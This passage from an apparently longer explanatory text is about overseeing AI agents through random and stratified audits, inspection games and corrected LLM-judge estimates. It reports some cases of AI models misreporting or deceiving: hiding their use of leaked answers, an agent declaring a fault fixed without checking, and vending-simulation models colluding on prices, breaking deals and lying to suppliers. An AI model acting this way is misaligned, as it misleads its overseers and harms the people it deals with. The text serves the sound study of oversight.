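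The fix is new code by the same agent, so it needs checking too. If the agent is asked why a duplicate invoice got through, it might correct the typing screen again, add a test for that screen and report the fault fixed, still without looking at the import program. A test of both typed and imported invoices, written by someone else, would be better evidence than the agent's second report.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise the longer-term problem of who will take over the code. When a human developer leaves, a colleague who has worked on the same code often can. If an agent wrote both the code and its fixes, there may be no such colleague when the vendor withdraws the agent.

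## Choosing which pieces of work to audit

A fault that raises no error, like the one in the invoice import program, may go unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. An *audit* is a costly, careful check of one piece of work, and people treat its result as ground truth. If an agent makes 10,000 payments in a year and each audit takes half an hour, auditing them all would take 5,000 hours, or the work of nearly three full-time clerks. The overseer therefore has to choose which payments to audit, and that choice determines what the audits can reveal.

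### How many random audits it takes

Suppose a share p of the agent's payments is wrong, and the overseer picks n payments at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being a correct payment, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong payment is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 25% of the payments are wrong, 16 audits have a just under 99% chance of finding at least one wrong payment, and 17 have a 99.2% chance. If only 1% are wrong, 17 audits have a 16% chance, and the overseer needs 299 audits for a 95% chance.

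| Share of payments that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers are nearly the same whether the agent makes 10,000 payments or a million. But the overseer has to draw each payment separately. If the overseer picks one day at random and audits every payment from that day, the audit misses mistakes from other days, however many payments it covers.

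The formula also shows what an overseer can conclude when every audited payment is correct. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean audits, the error rate could still be about 1%, which is 100 wrong payments out of 10,000. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean audits, or 1,500 hours of work. Random audits quickly expose an agent that fails often, but they take many hours to show that an agent almost never fails.

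### Giving larger payments a greater chance

The share of payments that are wrong can differ greatly from the share of money paid in error. In Richmond, a single wire transfer made up most of the value of the duplicate payments, and a small random sample would probably have missed it.

An auditor can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the work into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. According to FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British auditing standard on sampling, auditors often group items by value, which can reduce the sample they need without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. In its example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard, auditors examine every item that is too important to risk missing, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample the rest.

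The auditor then projects the errors in each sample to the group it came from and adds up the results. In an example in the American standard, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected total is $60,000. An overseer of an agent could also group work by type of task, or separate new suppliers from established ones.

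*Monetary-unit sampling* gives larger payments a greater chance of being audited by sampling dollars instead of payments. Suppose an agent has made payments totalling $1 million, and the overseer wants to sample 100 of those dollars. A program lists the payments end to end, picks a random dollar among the first 10,000, and takes every 10,000th dollar after it. The overseer audits each payment that contains one of these dollars. For a payment of up to $10,000, the chance of an audit is its amount divided by $10,000. Any larger payment is certain to be audited.

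| Payments | Total value | Chance of an audit for each | Expected audits | Expected audits in a simple random sample of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of $42,000 | $420,000 | 100% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 100 of $4,800 | $480,000 | 48% | 48 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 of $100 | $100,000 | 1% | 10 | 61.3 |

Both methods take about 68 audits, but the monetary-unit sample covers about 65% of the money and the simple random sample about 6%.

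The overseer projects an error by dividing it by the payment's chance of selection. A duplicate payment of $4,800 therefore represents $4,800 / 0.48 = $10,000 of errors. Even if all 100 sampled dollars belong to correct payments, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on errors at about 3% of the money, or $30,000. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a handbook for auditing US federal agencies, calls this allowance the sample's "basic precision."

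The method can miss some kinds of errors, though. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a page of audit software documentation, recommends it for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements, and no items recorded at zero.

Monetary-unit sampling can miss many small errors. Suppose the agent has sent 50 of the $100 payments to the wrong people. The monetary-unit sample includes only about ten of the small payments, so it misses all 50 mistakes about 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for the simple random sample. A financial auditor may not mind, because the mistakes total only $5,000. The overseer of an agent has more reason to care, because the same fault could send a $42,000 payment to the wrong person next month.

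Sampling by dollar value can't select an invoice that the agent never entered, and an invoice entered as $480 instead of $4,800 has a tenth of the proper chance of being selected. A simple random sample of the ledger would also miss the unentered invoice. The PCAOB therefore has auditors sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when they are looking for unrecorded sales. An overseer could start from delivery notes or customers' requests and check what the agent did about each. This would also catch the agent that should have put a ticket about a missing package on hold but wrote nothing.

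### Failures that the flags miss

When 1% of payments are wrong, random audits find about one mistake per hundred payments. Auditing payments that a rule, a judge or another detector has flagged usually finds many more. For example, if a detector flags 585 of 10,000 payments and audits show that 90 of those are wrong, the audits find about 15 mistakes per hundred.

If the overseer audits only flagged payments, however, nobody can tell what share of the mistakes the detector caught. It caught 90% if 10 of the other 9,415 payments are wrong, but only 10% if 810 are wrong, and the audits would look the same in both cases. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the true outcome is known only for work that somebody selected.

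The problem can also perpetuate itself. If the company trains its next detector on the audit results and treats all unaudited payments as correct, the new detector will learn to pass the kinds of mistakes that the old one missed. The second chair payment looks ordinary, so nothing flags it for audit, and the next detector has no example of such a duplicate to learn from.

The remedy is to reserve some audits for a random sample of the unflagged work. Suppose the overseer audits 300 unflagged payments and finds 3 wrong. That 1% error rate suggests that the detector missed about 94 mistakes and caught 90, for a detection rate of about 49%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged payments runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the detection rate could be from about 25% to 74%. More random audits would narrow the range, as could combining them with an automated judge's scores. But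 the overseer would learn even from this rough estimate that the detector may be missing half the mistakes, which auditing only flagged payments could not show.

The IRS has used random audits in this way for decades. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* describes a programme, launched in 2001, that randomly selected about 46,000 tax returns for examination over roughly three years, the agency's first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988. The sample included extra high-income returns so that researchers could draw conclusions about that group too.

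The IRS uses such audits to estimate part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the IRS put the gap for 2014 to 2016 at $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax owed. GAO also criticised the IRS for not documenting key parts of an AI method it had recently tried for selecting taxpayers. Documentation matters for the statistics as well as for accountability, because nobody can correctly project the results to all taxpayers without knowing each return's chance of selection.

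### When the agent responds to audits

The calculations so far assume that the overseer's actions don't affect the error rate. But an agent that learns from audits may change its behaviour, and the overseer may respond by auditing more or less. Economists model this interaction with *inspection games*.

In a simple version, the agent can verify each payment or skip verification. Skipping saves it effort worth 10, but it loses 100 if the overseer audits the payment. The overseer loses 20 for each audit and 400 for each uncaught failure. In this version, skipping always leads to a failure, and an audit always catches it in time.

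| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent verifies | Agent 0, overseer −20 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Agent skips | Agent −90, overseer −20 | Agent +10, overseer −400 |

In the only equilibrium, the overseer and the agent both choose at random, the overseer whether to audit and the agent whether to verify its work. Any fixed pair of choices is unstable. If the overseer never audits, the agent always skips verification, which makes it worthwhile to audit everything. But if the overseer audits everything, the agent verifies everything, and the audits waste money.

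If the overseer audits a share a of payments, the agent expects to gain 10 − 100a by skipping. It is indifferent between skipping and verifying when this is zero, so

a = 10/100 = 10%

If the agent skips a share s of verifications, each audit saves the overseer 400s on average and costs 20. The overseer is indifferent when these are equal, so

s = 20/400 = 5%

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty doubles to 200, the agent is indifferent when 10 − 200a = 0, so the audit rate falls to 5%. But the skipping rate stays at 5%, because neither the cost of an audit nor the cost of a failure has changed. The share of payments with an uncaught failure rises from 4.5% (5% × 90%) to 4.75% (5% × 95%). Reducing the cost of an audit from 20 to 10 would help more, because the skipping rate would fall to 2.5%.

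### Committing to an audit rate

If the overseer can commit in advance to auditing 11% of payments, the agent expects to lose 1 each time it skips verification, so it always verifies. The overseer's average cost is then 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 per payment, compared with 20 in the equilibrium without commitment. A higher penalty now helps, because doubling it lets the overseer halve the audit rate and still deter skipping.

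The commitment to audit is hard to keep because once the agent always verifies, every audit finds nothing, and a manager who wants to save money will be tempted to stop. If the agent can learn that the audits have stopped, it will start skipping verification again. The overseer can guard against this by having a program choose which payments to audit after the agent has finished them, and by giving someone else control of the audit budget.

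*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies commitment in a more general setting. Its "agents" are people or firms that may exaggerate a claim, such as applicants for a benefit with an asset limit. The paper proves that an overseer who commits to the best audit policy is never worse off when penalties rise or audits become cheaper.

One of their examples shows why the overseer should keep the audit rate slightly above the threshold. Half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to 2. Someone who falsely claims the larger payment gains 1 but loses 4 if audited, so lying stops being profitable at an audit rate of 25%. At exactly 25%, applicants do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so the overseer can count on a payoff of only 0.25, compared with nearly 1.875 at a rate just above 25%. The overseer audits only claims for the larger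 payment, because nobody gains by falsely claiming the smaller one. For the same reason, an agent's claim of "done" usually deserves more audits than its claim of "could not complete".

Das and colleagues also consider an overseer with a fixed number of audits. If that number is too small, everyone can profit by claiming the largest payment, because more false claims make each one less likely to be audited. The chance of an audit also falls when an agent's workload grows. An overseer who audits 99 of 900 payments a month is checking 11% of them. If the agent starts making 1,800 payments a month and the overseer still audits 99, the rate falls to 5.5% and skipping becomes profitable.

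Das and colleagues prove that the overseer gains no advantage by adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims if penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments as claims get larger. A fixed rule is also easier to publish and enforce.

Commitment can also work so well that the result is suspect. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays an AI provider for work but can't see which model the provider uses. The provider may secretly use a cheaper one. The customer first sees a cheap signal, such as the result of a few tests, and can then pay for a closer inspection.

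Suppose the customer inspects 10% of the code modules that pass the first tests and pays a $50 bonus for each inspected module that proves to be good. Inspecting 1% and paying $500 gives the provider the same expected bonus with a tenth of the inspections. The customer can keep cutting inspections toward zero and raising the bonus without limit, so there is no best contract. In the payment example, a penalty of 1 million would deter skipping with an audit rate of just over 0.001%, but the overseer would then audit a payment only about once every ten years.

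Saig and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, as in the original inspection game, or if the contract lets an inspection reduce the payment but never increase it.

They also tested contracts without random inspection on real data. For answers by three OpenAI models to 805 prompts, the best contract had the customer inspect only short answers. It was worth 14% more to the customer than the best alternative that didn't choose inspections this way. The 14% figure assumes a good answer is worth $2, so it may not apply to other work. In a second study, on coding tasks, the best policy depended on the cost of inspection. When inspection was cheap, the customer inspected code that had passed all the initial tests. At higher costs, the customer inspected only code that had failed them all, and at still higher costs, nothing.

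### What a penalty means for an AI system

A clerk can lose a bonus or a job, but an AI agent has no salary, so "loses 100" has no obvious meaning for it. If the agent's model stays the same from one audit to the next, the agent can't learn from the audits. It skips verification at whatever rate its training produced, so the inspection game doesn't apply. The overseer can still use random audits to measure that rate.

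The overseer can mention audits in the agent's instructions, but this warning may change what the agent reports more than how it works. In Anthropic's tests, describing the use of leaked answers as cheating made models less likely to admit using them.

A penalty can also fall on the company behind the model, as in the contracts that Saig and colleagues study. The company cares about money and can respond by using a better model. The penalty therefore gives it a reason to supply an agent that verifies payments, even though the agent itself gains no direct reason to do so.

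The closest equivalent to punishing the agent is a training update that makes the penalised behaviour less likely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentive" in this sense, which doesn't require the model to think about rewards at all. In their game, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check. Both are models in training. The equilibrium is

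audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Ω is what the solver gains from a bad answer, and r_A − r_M is what it loses if the auditor catches one. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a bad answer, loses r_audit on every check, and loses a further r_fp if the answer was good. With the numbers from the payment example and r_fp = 0, the formulas give an audit rate of 10% and good work in 95% of cases, the same as before. The r_fp term matters in practice because an audit may delay a correct payment. If each delay costs 40, the skipping rate rises from 5% to 13.6%.

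Models that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium. As the solver improves, the auditor gains less from checking and may learn to stop, and the solver can then get worse again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a program that changed both models' rewards during training. After each round, it chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well earlier choices had worked.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver could write code or decline, and the auditor could write one test intended to make the code fail. Wrong code fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, while training with fixed rewards left it at about 60%. They report a 52% reduction compared with their best alternative.

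Part of the improvement came from declining more problems. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver gave wrong code in 56.8% of cases, compared with 84.0% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The researchers could also run the code to see whether it worked, while a payment agent's overseer would have to find out through audits.

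The size of a penalty also has a less definite meaning in training than in the game. Agarwal and colleagues used a common training method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. With such methods, doubling a penalty may have much less than double the effect on the model's behaviour. To find the right audit rate, an overseer therefore has to measure how the agent's behaviour changes rather than calculate the rate from the penalty.

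### When the auditor is wrong

Audits are also sometimes wrong. An auditor who compares the second chair invoice only with the ledger and the bank statement will conclude that the payment was correct. The American standard calls the risk of such mistakes *nonsampling risk*, because it would remain even if the auditor checked every item.

If an audit detects a wrong payment with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. Suppose auditors recognise only half of the wrong payments, so d is 0.5. With an error rate of 1%, the overseer then needs 598 audits instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. After 300 clean audits, the upper bound on the error rate is 2% instead of 1%. In the inspection game, the equilibrium audit rate doubles to 20% and the skipping rate doubles to 10%.

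A detection rate of one half is plausible. The IRS statistically corrects the estimate from its random audits for errors that examiners missed, and GAO reports that this nearly doubles the estimate. The correction implies that experienced examiners missed nearly half of the problem even in thorough audits.

False alarms matter too when errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong and auditors mistakenly fault 1% of the correct ones, a full audit would report about 99 false errors along with the real ones, making the agent's error rate look about twice as high as it is. If the company trains the agent on these results, about half of the penalties will be for correct work.

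The overseer can measure both kinds of error by having a second auditor repeat some audits without seeing the first result. The overseer can also estimate d directly by adding a few payments with known mistakes to the sample, if the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

Audits need a rule for missing evidence. Under the British standard, auditors must count an item as an error if they can't carry out a check or a suitable alternative, for example because documents have disappeared. An overseer who left such items out of the results would reward an agent for keeping poor records.

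The British standard also requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error. FRC notes that errors may share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, and that auditors may then examine every item with that feature. This method is especially useful with software, which tends to repeat a mistake under the same conditions. If an audit uncovers the second chair payment, the overseer can search for every pair of invoices whose numbers differ only in punctuation. One random audit could lead the overseer to dozens of duplicates. The overseer should record those separately, because including them in the random sample would make the estimated error rate too high.

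### Auditing people's understanding

When agents write most of the code, there may be nobody left who knows how it works. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed in October that AI companies audit people's understanding directly. A comprehension audit examines what the people responsible for a piece of work understand about it, much like an oral exam.

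1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model is trained. They choose some for their importance or because of warning signs, and others at random.
2. They study the code and records before telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to catch up.
4. The team explains the work without using AI to produce the answers. Each important question needs at least one person who can answer it.
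5. The auditors decide whether the team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails.

The team has to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for its decisions in depth. It doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

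Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding a failure if teams would fail 25% of the time. The 25% is an assumption, since nobody has run such audits at an AI company. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be only 58%, so the proposal relies on warning signs to find rarer failures. It also requires auditors to carry out every audit selected at random, because skipping some would gradually turn the random sample into another selective one. Auditors may drop other cases that look harmless after a first review.

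Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes from 224 organisations with public AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, although regular contributors also submitted far more code than before, so the rate would have fallen similarly even if each reviewer had written as many comments as before. The figures don't measure how well people understand the code, which is part of the argument for testing that directly.

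Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has practical weaknesses. Few people outside the AI companies have the necessary expertise, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. The grading rules are also untested, and two auditors might disagree about what counts as adequate understanding. The researchers recommend a trial in which failures would not yet block releases.

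The proposal is for leading AI companies, but a smaller version could help with the accounting software. An auditor could ask the person responsible for the duplicate-invoice fix to name every place where the software compares invoice numbers. Someone who understood the code would mention the import program, which someone who had only read the agent's report would probably miss. A good answer wouldn't prove that the comparison works in both places, so the overseer would still need to test it and audit some payments.

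## Correcting an automated judge with a small audited sample

An overseer can estimate how often an agent fails by running an LLM judge on every transcript and using a few audits to correct for the judge's mistakes. The judge takes seconds per transcript, while an audit takes half an hour.

Suppose an agent has completed 10,400 tasks. The overseer audits 400 of them, picked at random, and runs the judge on all 10,400. The judge flags 12% of the 10,000 unaudited tasks as failures. Its record on the audited tasks is as follows.

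| Audit result | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Success | 40 | 340 | 380 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The judge's detection rate is 60% (12/20), and its false-alarm rate is 10.5% (40/380). It agrees with the audits on 352 of 400 tasks (88%). A judge that never flagged anything would agree on more, 95%. The judge's raw flag rate of 12% is more than twice the 5% failure rate in the audits. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people.

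### Two ways to correct the flag rate

Some of the judge's flags are failures it detected and the rest are false alarms. If θ is the true failure rate, then

flag rate = detection rate × θ + false-alarm rate × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which in the example is (12% − 10.5%) / (60% − 10.5%), or about 3.0%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges.

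The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much it typically varies from one random sample to another, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. If the overseer knew the judge's two error rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. But the overseer has to estimate both rates from the 400 audits, which raises it to 3.2 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If the judge had wrongly flagged 46 audited successes instead of 40, the estimate would be below zero, and if it had flagged 34, the estimate would be 6%.

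*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the audits instead and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = audited failure rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on unaudited work − its flag rate on audited work)

The judge flagged 13% of the audited tasks but 12% of the others, which suggests the random sample happened to contain slightly too many failures. The number λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5% + (12% − 13%) = 4.0%. With λ = 0.2, it is 4.8%.

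*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that minimizes the standard error. In the audits, 23% of flagged tasks had failed (12 of 52), compared with 2.3% of unflagged ones (8 of 348). The failure rate therefore rises by only about 0.2 percentage points for each one-point rise in the flag rate, so the best λ is about 0.2, whereas a λ of 1 treats every extra flag as an extra failure.

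With m audited and n unaudited tasks, the squared standard error is

θ(1 − θ)/m + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n) − 2λc/m

Here p is the flag rate and c is the covariance between flags and failures. The covariance is the share of tasks that both failed and got a flag, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated: 3% − (5% × 13%) = 2.35%.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Audits alone with the same precision |
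|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0 | 5.0% | 1.09 points | 2.9% to 7.1% | 400 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.2 | 4.8% | 1.03 points | 2.8% to 6.8% | 444 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1 | 4.0% | 1.7 points | 0.6% to 7.4% | about 160 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.02 | 3.0% | 3.2 points | 0% to 9.3% | about 45 |

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is the same formula with λ = 1/J, where J is the judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. In the example, J is 0.495, so a one-point difference in flags moves the estimate by about two points. If the judge is close to guessing, J is near zero and the Rogan–Gladen adjustment becomes enormous, whereas the best λ shrinks towards zero and leaves the audit estimate nearly unchanged.

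Chen and colleagues found the same order on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used a tenth of the votes to correct the judges GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. With the best λ, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide. They were 35 to 44 points wide with λ = 1 and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which made the Rogan–Gladen intervals nearly useless.

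### How many audits a judge saves

With the best λ, the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth 44 extra audits, or 22 hours of work. Running the judge on more tasks hardly helps, since even unlimited verdicts would be worth only 46. The limit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the audit results:

ρ² = c² / [θ(1 − θ) × p(1 − p)]

With unlimited verdicts from the judge, m audits give an estimate as precise as m/(1 − ρ²) audits would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the audit results. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example ρ² is about 0.10, so by this rule the judge is too poor to use.

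When failures are rare, reducing a judge's false alarms can help more than making it catch more failures. The table shows three judges of the same agent, which fails on 5% of its tasks.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | ρ² | Value of 400 audits plus 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.5% | 0.10 | 444 audits |
| 100% | 10.5% | 0.30 | 561 audits |
| 60% | 1% | 0.44 | 689 audits |

The Rogan–Gladen correction reduces the number of audits needed only if the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues compare it with a direct estimate using the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and successes has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help if half the tasks fail, and about 96% of the time if 5% fail. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough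 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Deciding whether an agent is safe to use

Often the overseer only needs to know whether an agent's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. If the failure rate is above the limit, the test should approve the agent at most 5% of the time.

1. Set a limit α, such as 8%.
2. Estimate the judge's detection rate D and false-alarm rate F from the audits.
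3. Calculate the flag rate expected at the limit, F + (D − F) × α. In the example it is 14.5%.
4. Subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flag rate, D and F. Here the margin is 2.8 points, which leaves 11.6%.
5. Approve the agent if the judge's flag rate is lower than that.

The observed flag rate is 12%, so the agent fails the test. But a similar test on the audits alone would approve it, because that test requires an audited failure rate below 5.8% and the actual figure is 5%. Adding the judge has made the decision worse informed. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their test is better than audits alone at recognising good agents only if

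(D − F)² > [α²D(1 − D)/θ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

With θ = 5%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 2.4, so this judge falls far short.

The proof assumes that the audits are correct, that the judge does better than chance, and that both sets of tasks are independent samples from the same population. Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. With 20 audited failures, the real risk could be noticeably above 5%. They acknowledge that their approximation may be less precise when failures are rare.

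The tests used classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and unsafe answers from the older model Alpaca-7B. The rate of wrong approvals stayed near the intended 5%. The method beat direct testing when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Neither matched an ideal version given the judge's true error rates, so much of the judge's potential value depends on measuring those rates well.

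Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that value in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method finds the combination of failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that makes all the observed counts most likely, while keeping the judge's two rates within ranges that the audits make plausible. In the worked example, these ranges would be about 47% to 71% for detection and 9% to 13% for false alarms. The best fit without limits has a detection rate of 58%, a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a failure rate of 4.8%. Both of the judge's rates are already within their ranges, so the limits change nothing here, and the result is the same as with the best λ.

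The limits matter more when there are few audits. On the kinds of data Feng and colleagues used, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping tasks by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains come from accepting a small bias in return for less random variation.

The theory behind the method covers only fixed values for the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, not ranges estimated from the same audits. It shows that if the fixed values are wrong, the resulting bias doesn't disappear with more data. When 5% of tasks fail, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the detection rate.

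### When the agent or the work changes

Suppose an overseer reuses last month's 400 audits after the agent's failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, while the judge's error rates have stayed the same. The judge now flags 15.5% of tasks. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer, 10%, but prediction-powered inference gives 7.5% with λ = 1 and 5.5% with λ = 0.2, because it starts from the old audited failure rate. Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan–Gladen correction, despite its larger standard error, because it stays accurate when the failure rate changes but the judge's error rates don't.

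But a new agent can also change the judge's error rates. Li found that judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable coding agents. Suppose a new version fails on 8% of tasks but writes more polished reports, so the judge flags only 40% of failures and 8% of successes. The share of tasks flagged falls to 10.6%. Using the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate is about 0.1%, so the agent seems almost perfect even though it has become worse.

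Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge Mistral Large was worse at assessing Gemma's answers; its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

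Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the values. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates across models, but a small one doesn't make doing so safe. On mathematics questions, where the difference in J could have been due to chance, correcting with shared error rates still produced a clear winner between two models that were nearly tied.

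A change in the task mix can have the same effect even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of successful invoice tasks and 20% of successful refunds. If refunds grow from just over a third of the work to 60%, the average false-alarm rate rises from 10.5% to 14%. Correcting with the old rate would then make an unchanged 5% failure rate look like 11.7%. Making a separate estimate for each kind of task avoids this, but each kind then needs enough audits of its own.

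Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not and corrected the results with error rates estimated from 164 pairs. It lists this assumption as a limitation.

Replacing the judge is easier than replacing the agent. The overseer can run the new judge on the tasks people have already audited and calculate its error rates without new audits. A new agent produces new work, so the overseer has to audit some of it.

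### When the audited tasks are not a random sample

Auditors often prefer to check flagged work. Suppose they audit 200 flagged tasks and 200 unflagged ones, and find 46 failures among the flagged tasks and 5 among the unflagged. The audited failure rate is 12.8%, far above the true rate, because flagged tasks make up half the audited tasks but only 12% of all tasks. In this sample, the judge seems to detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 44% of successes, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of about −70%. Prediction-powered inference gives −25% with λ = 1. With λ = 0.2 it gives a plausible 5.2%, because that λ matches the real difference in failure rates between flagged and unflagged tasks.

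As in stratified sampling, the overseer can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of the work: 12% × 23% + 88% × 2.5% = 5.0%.

This correction isn't possible if the auditors pick tasks because they are easy to check. The estimates may then look reasonable and still be wrong. Complaints are an easy source of known failures, but they create a similar problem because they include few double payments. If the judge is better at recognising the failures people complain about than other failures, its estimated detection rate will be too high and the corrected failure rate will be too low.

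Mistakes in the audits also carry over into the correction. If the judge flags the second chair payment but an auditor wrongly approves it, the table counts a correct flag as a false alarm. More verdicts from the judge won't fix such mistakes.

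## Scoring and training agents on real outcomes

An overseer can use real outcomes, as well as an accurate failure rate, to choose between agents or to improve one. *Outcome-linked evaluation* means scoring an agent by the later real results of its work instead of by its answer or by a test when it hands in the work. Existing tests approximate this by measuring the money left in a business, the payment attached to freelance work, or a client's acceptance of the work.

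### Money left in a business

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. It also deals with failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

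When Andon Labs released the test in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. In a later run, three newer models operated competing machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition affects prices, so the two balances aren't directly comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the standard version.

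An agent's final balance reflects mistakes that nobody wrote a test for, since an agent that pays a supplier twice ends the year with less money. But the balance counts only the agent's own money. In a vending machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. In a real market, the price agreements would probably have been illegal, and a supplier who discovered a lie might have stopped delivering.

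Luck also affects scores. In the original Vending-Bench of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's business was worth $2,218 on average, but its worst run ended at $476, less than the $500 it started with. Suppose a model's final balance has a standard deviation of $3,000 across runs. The average of five runs then has a standard error of $3,000/√5, or about $1,340. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about $1,900, so a $2,000 lead could easily be due to chance.

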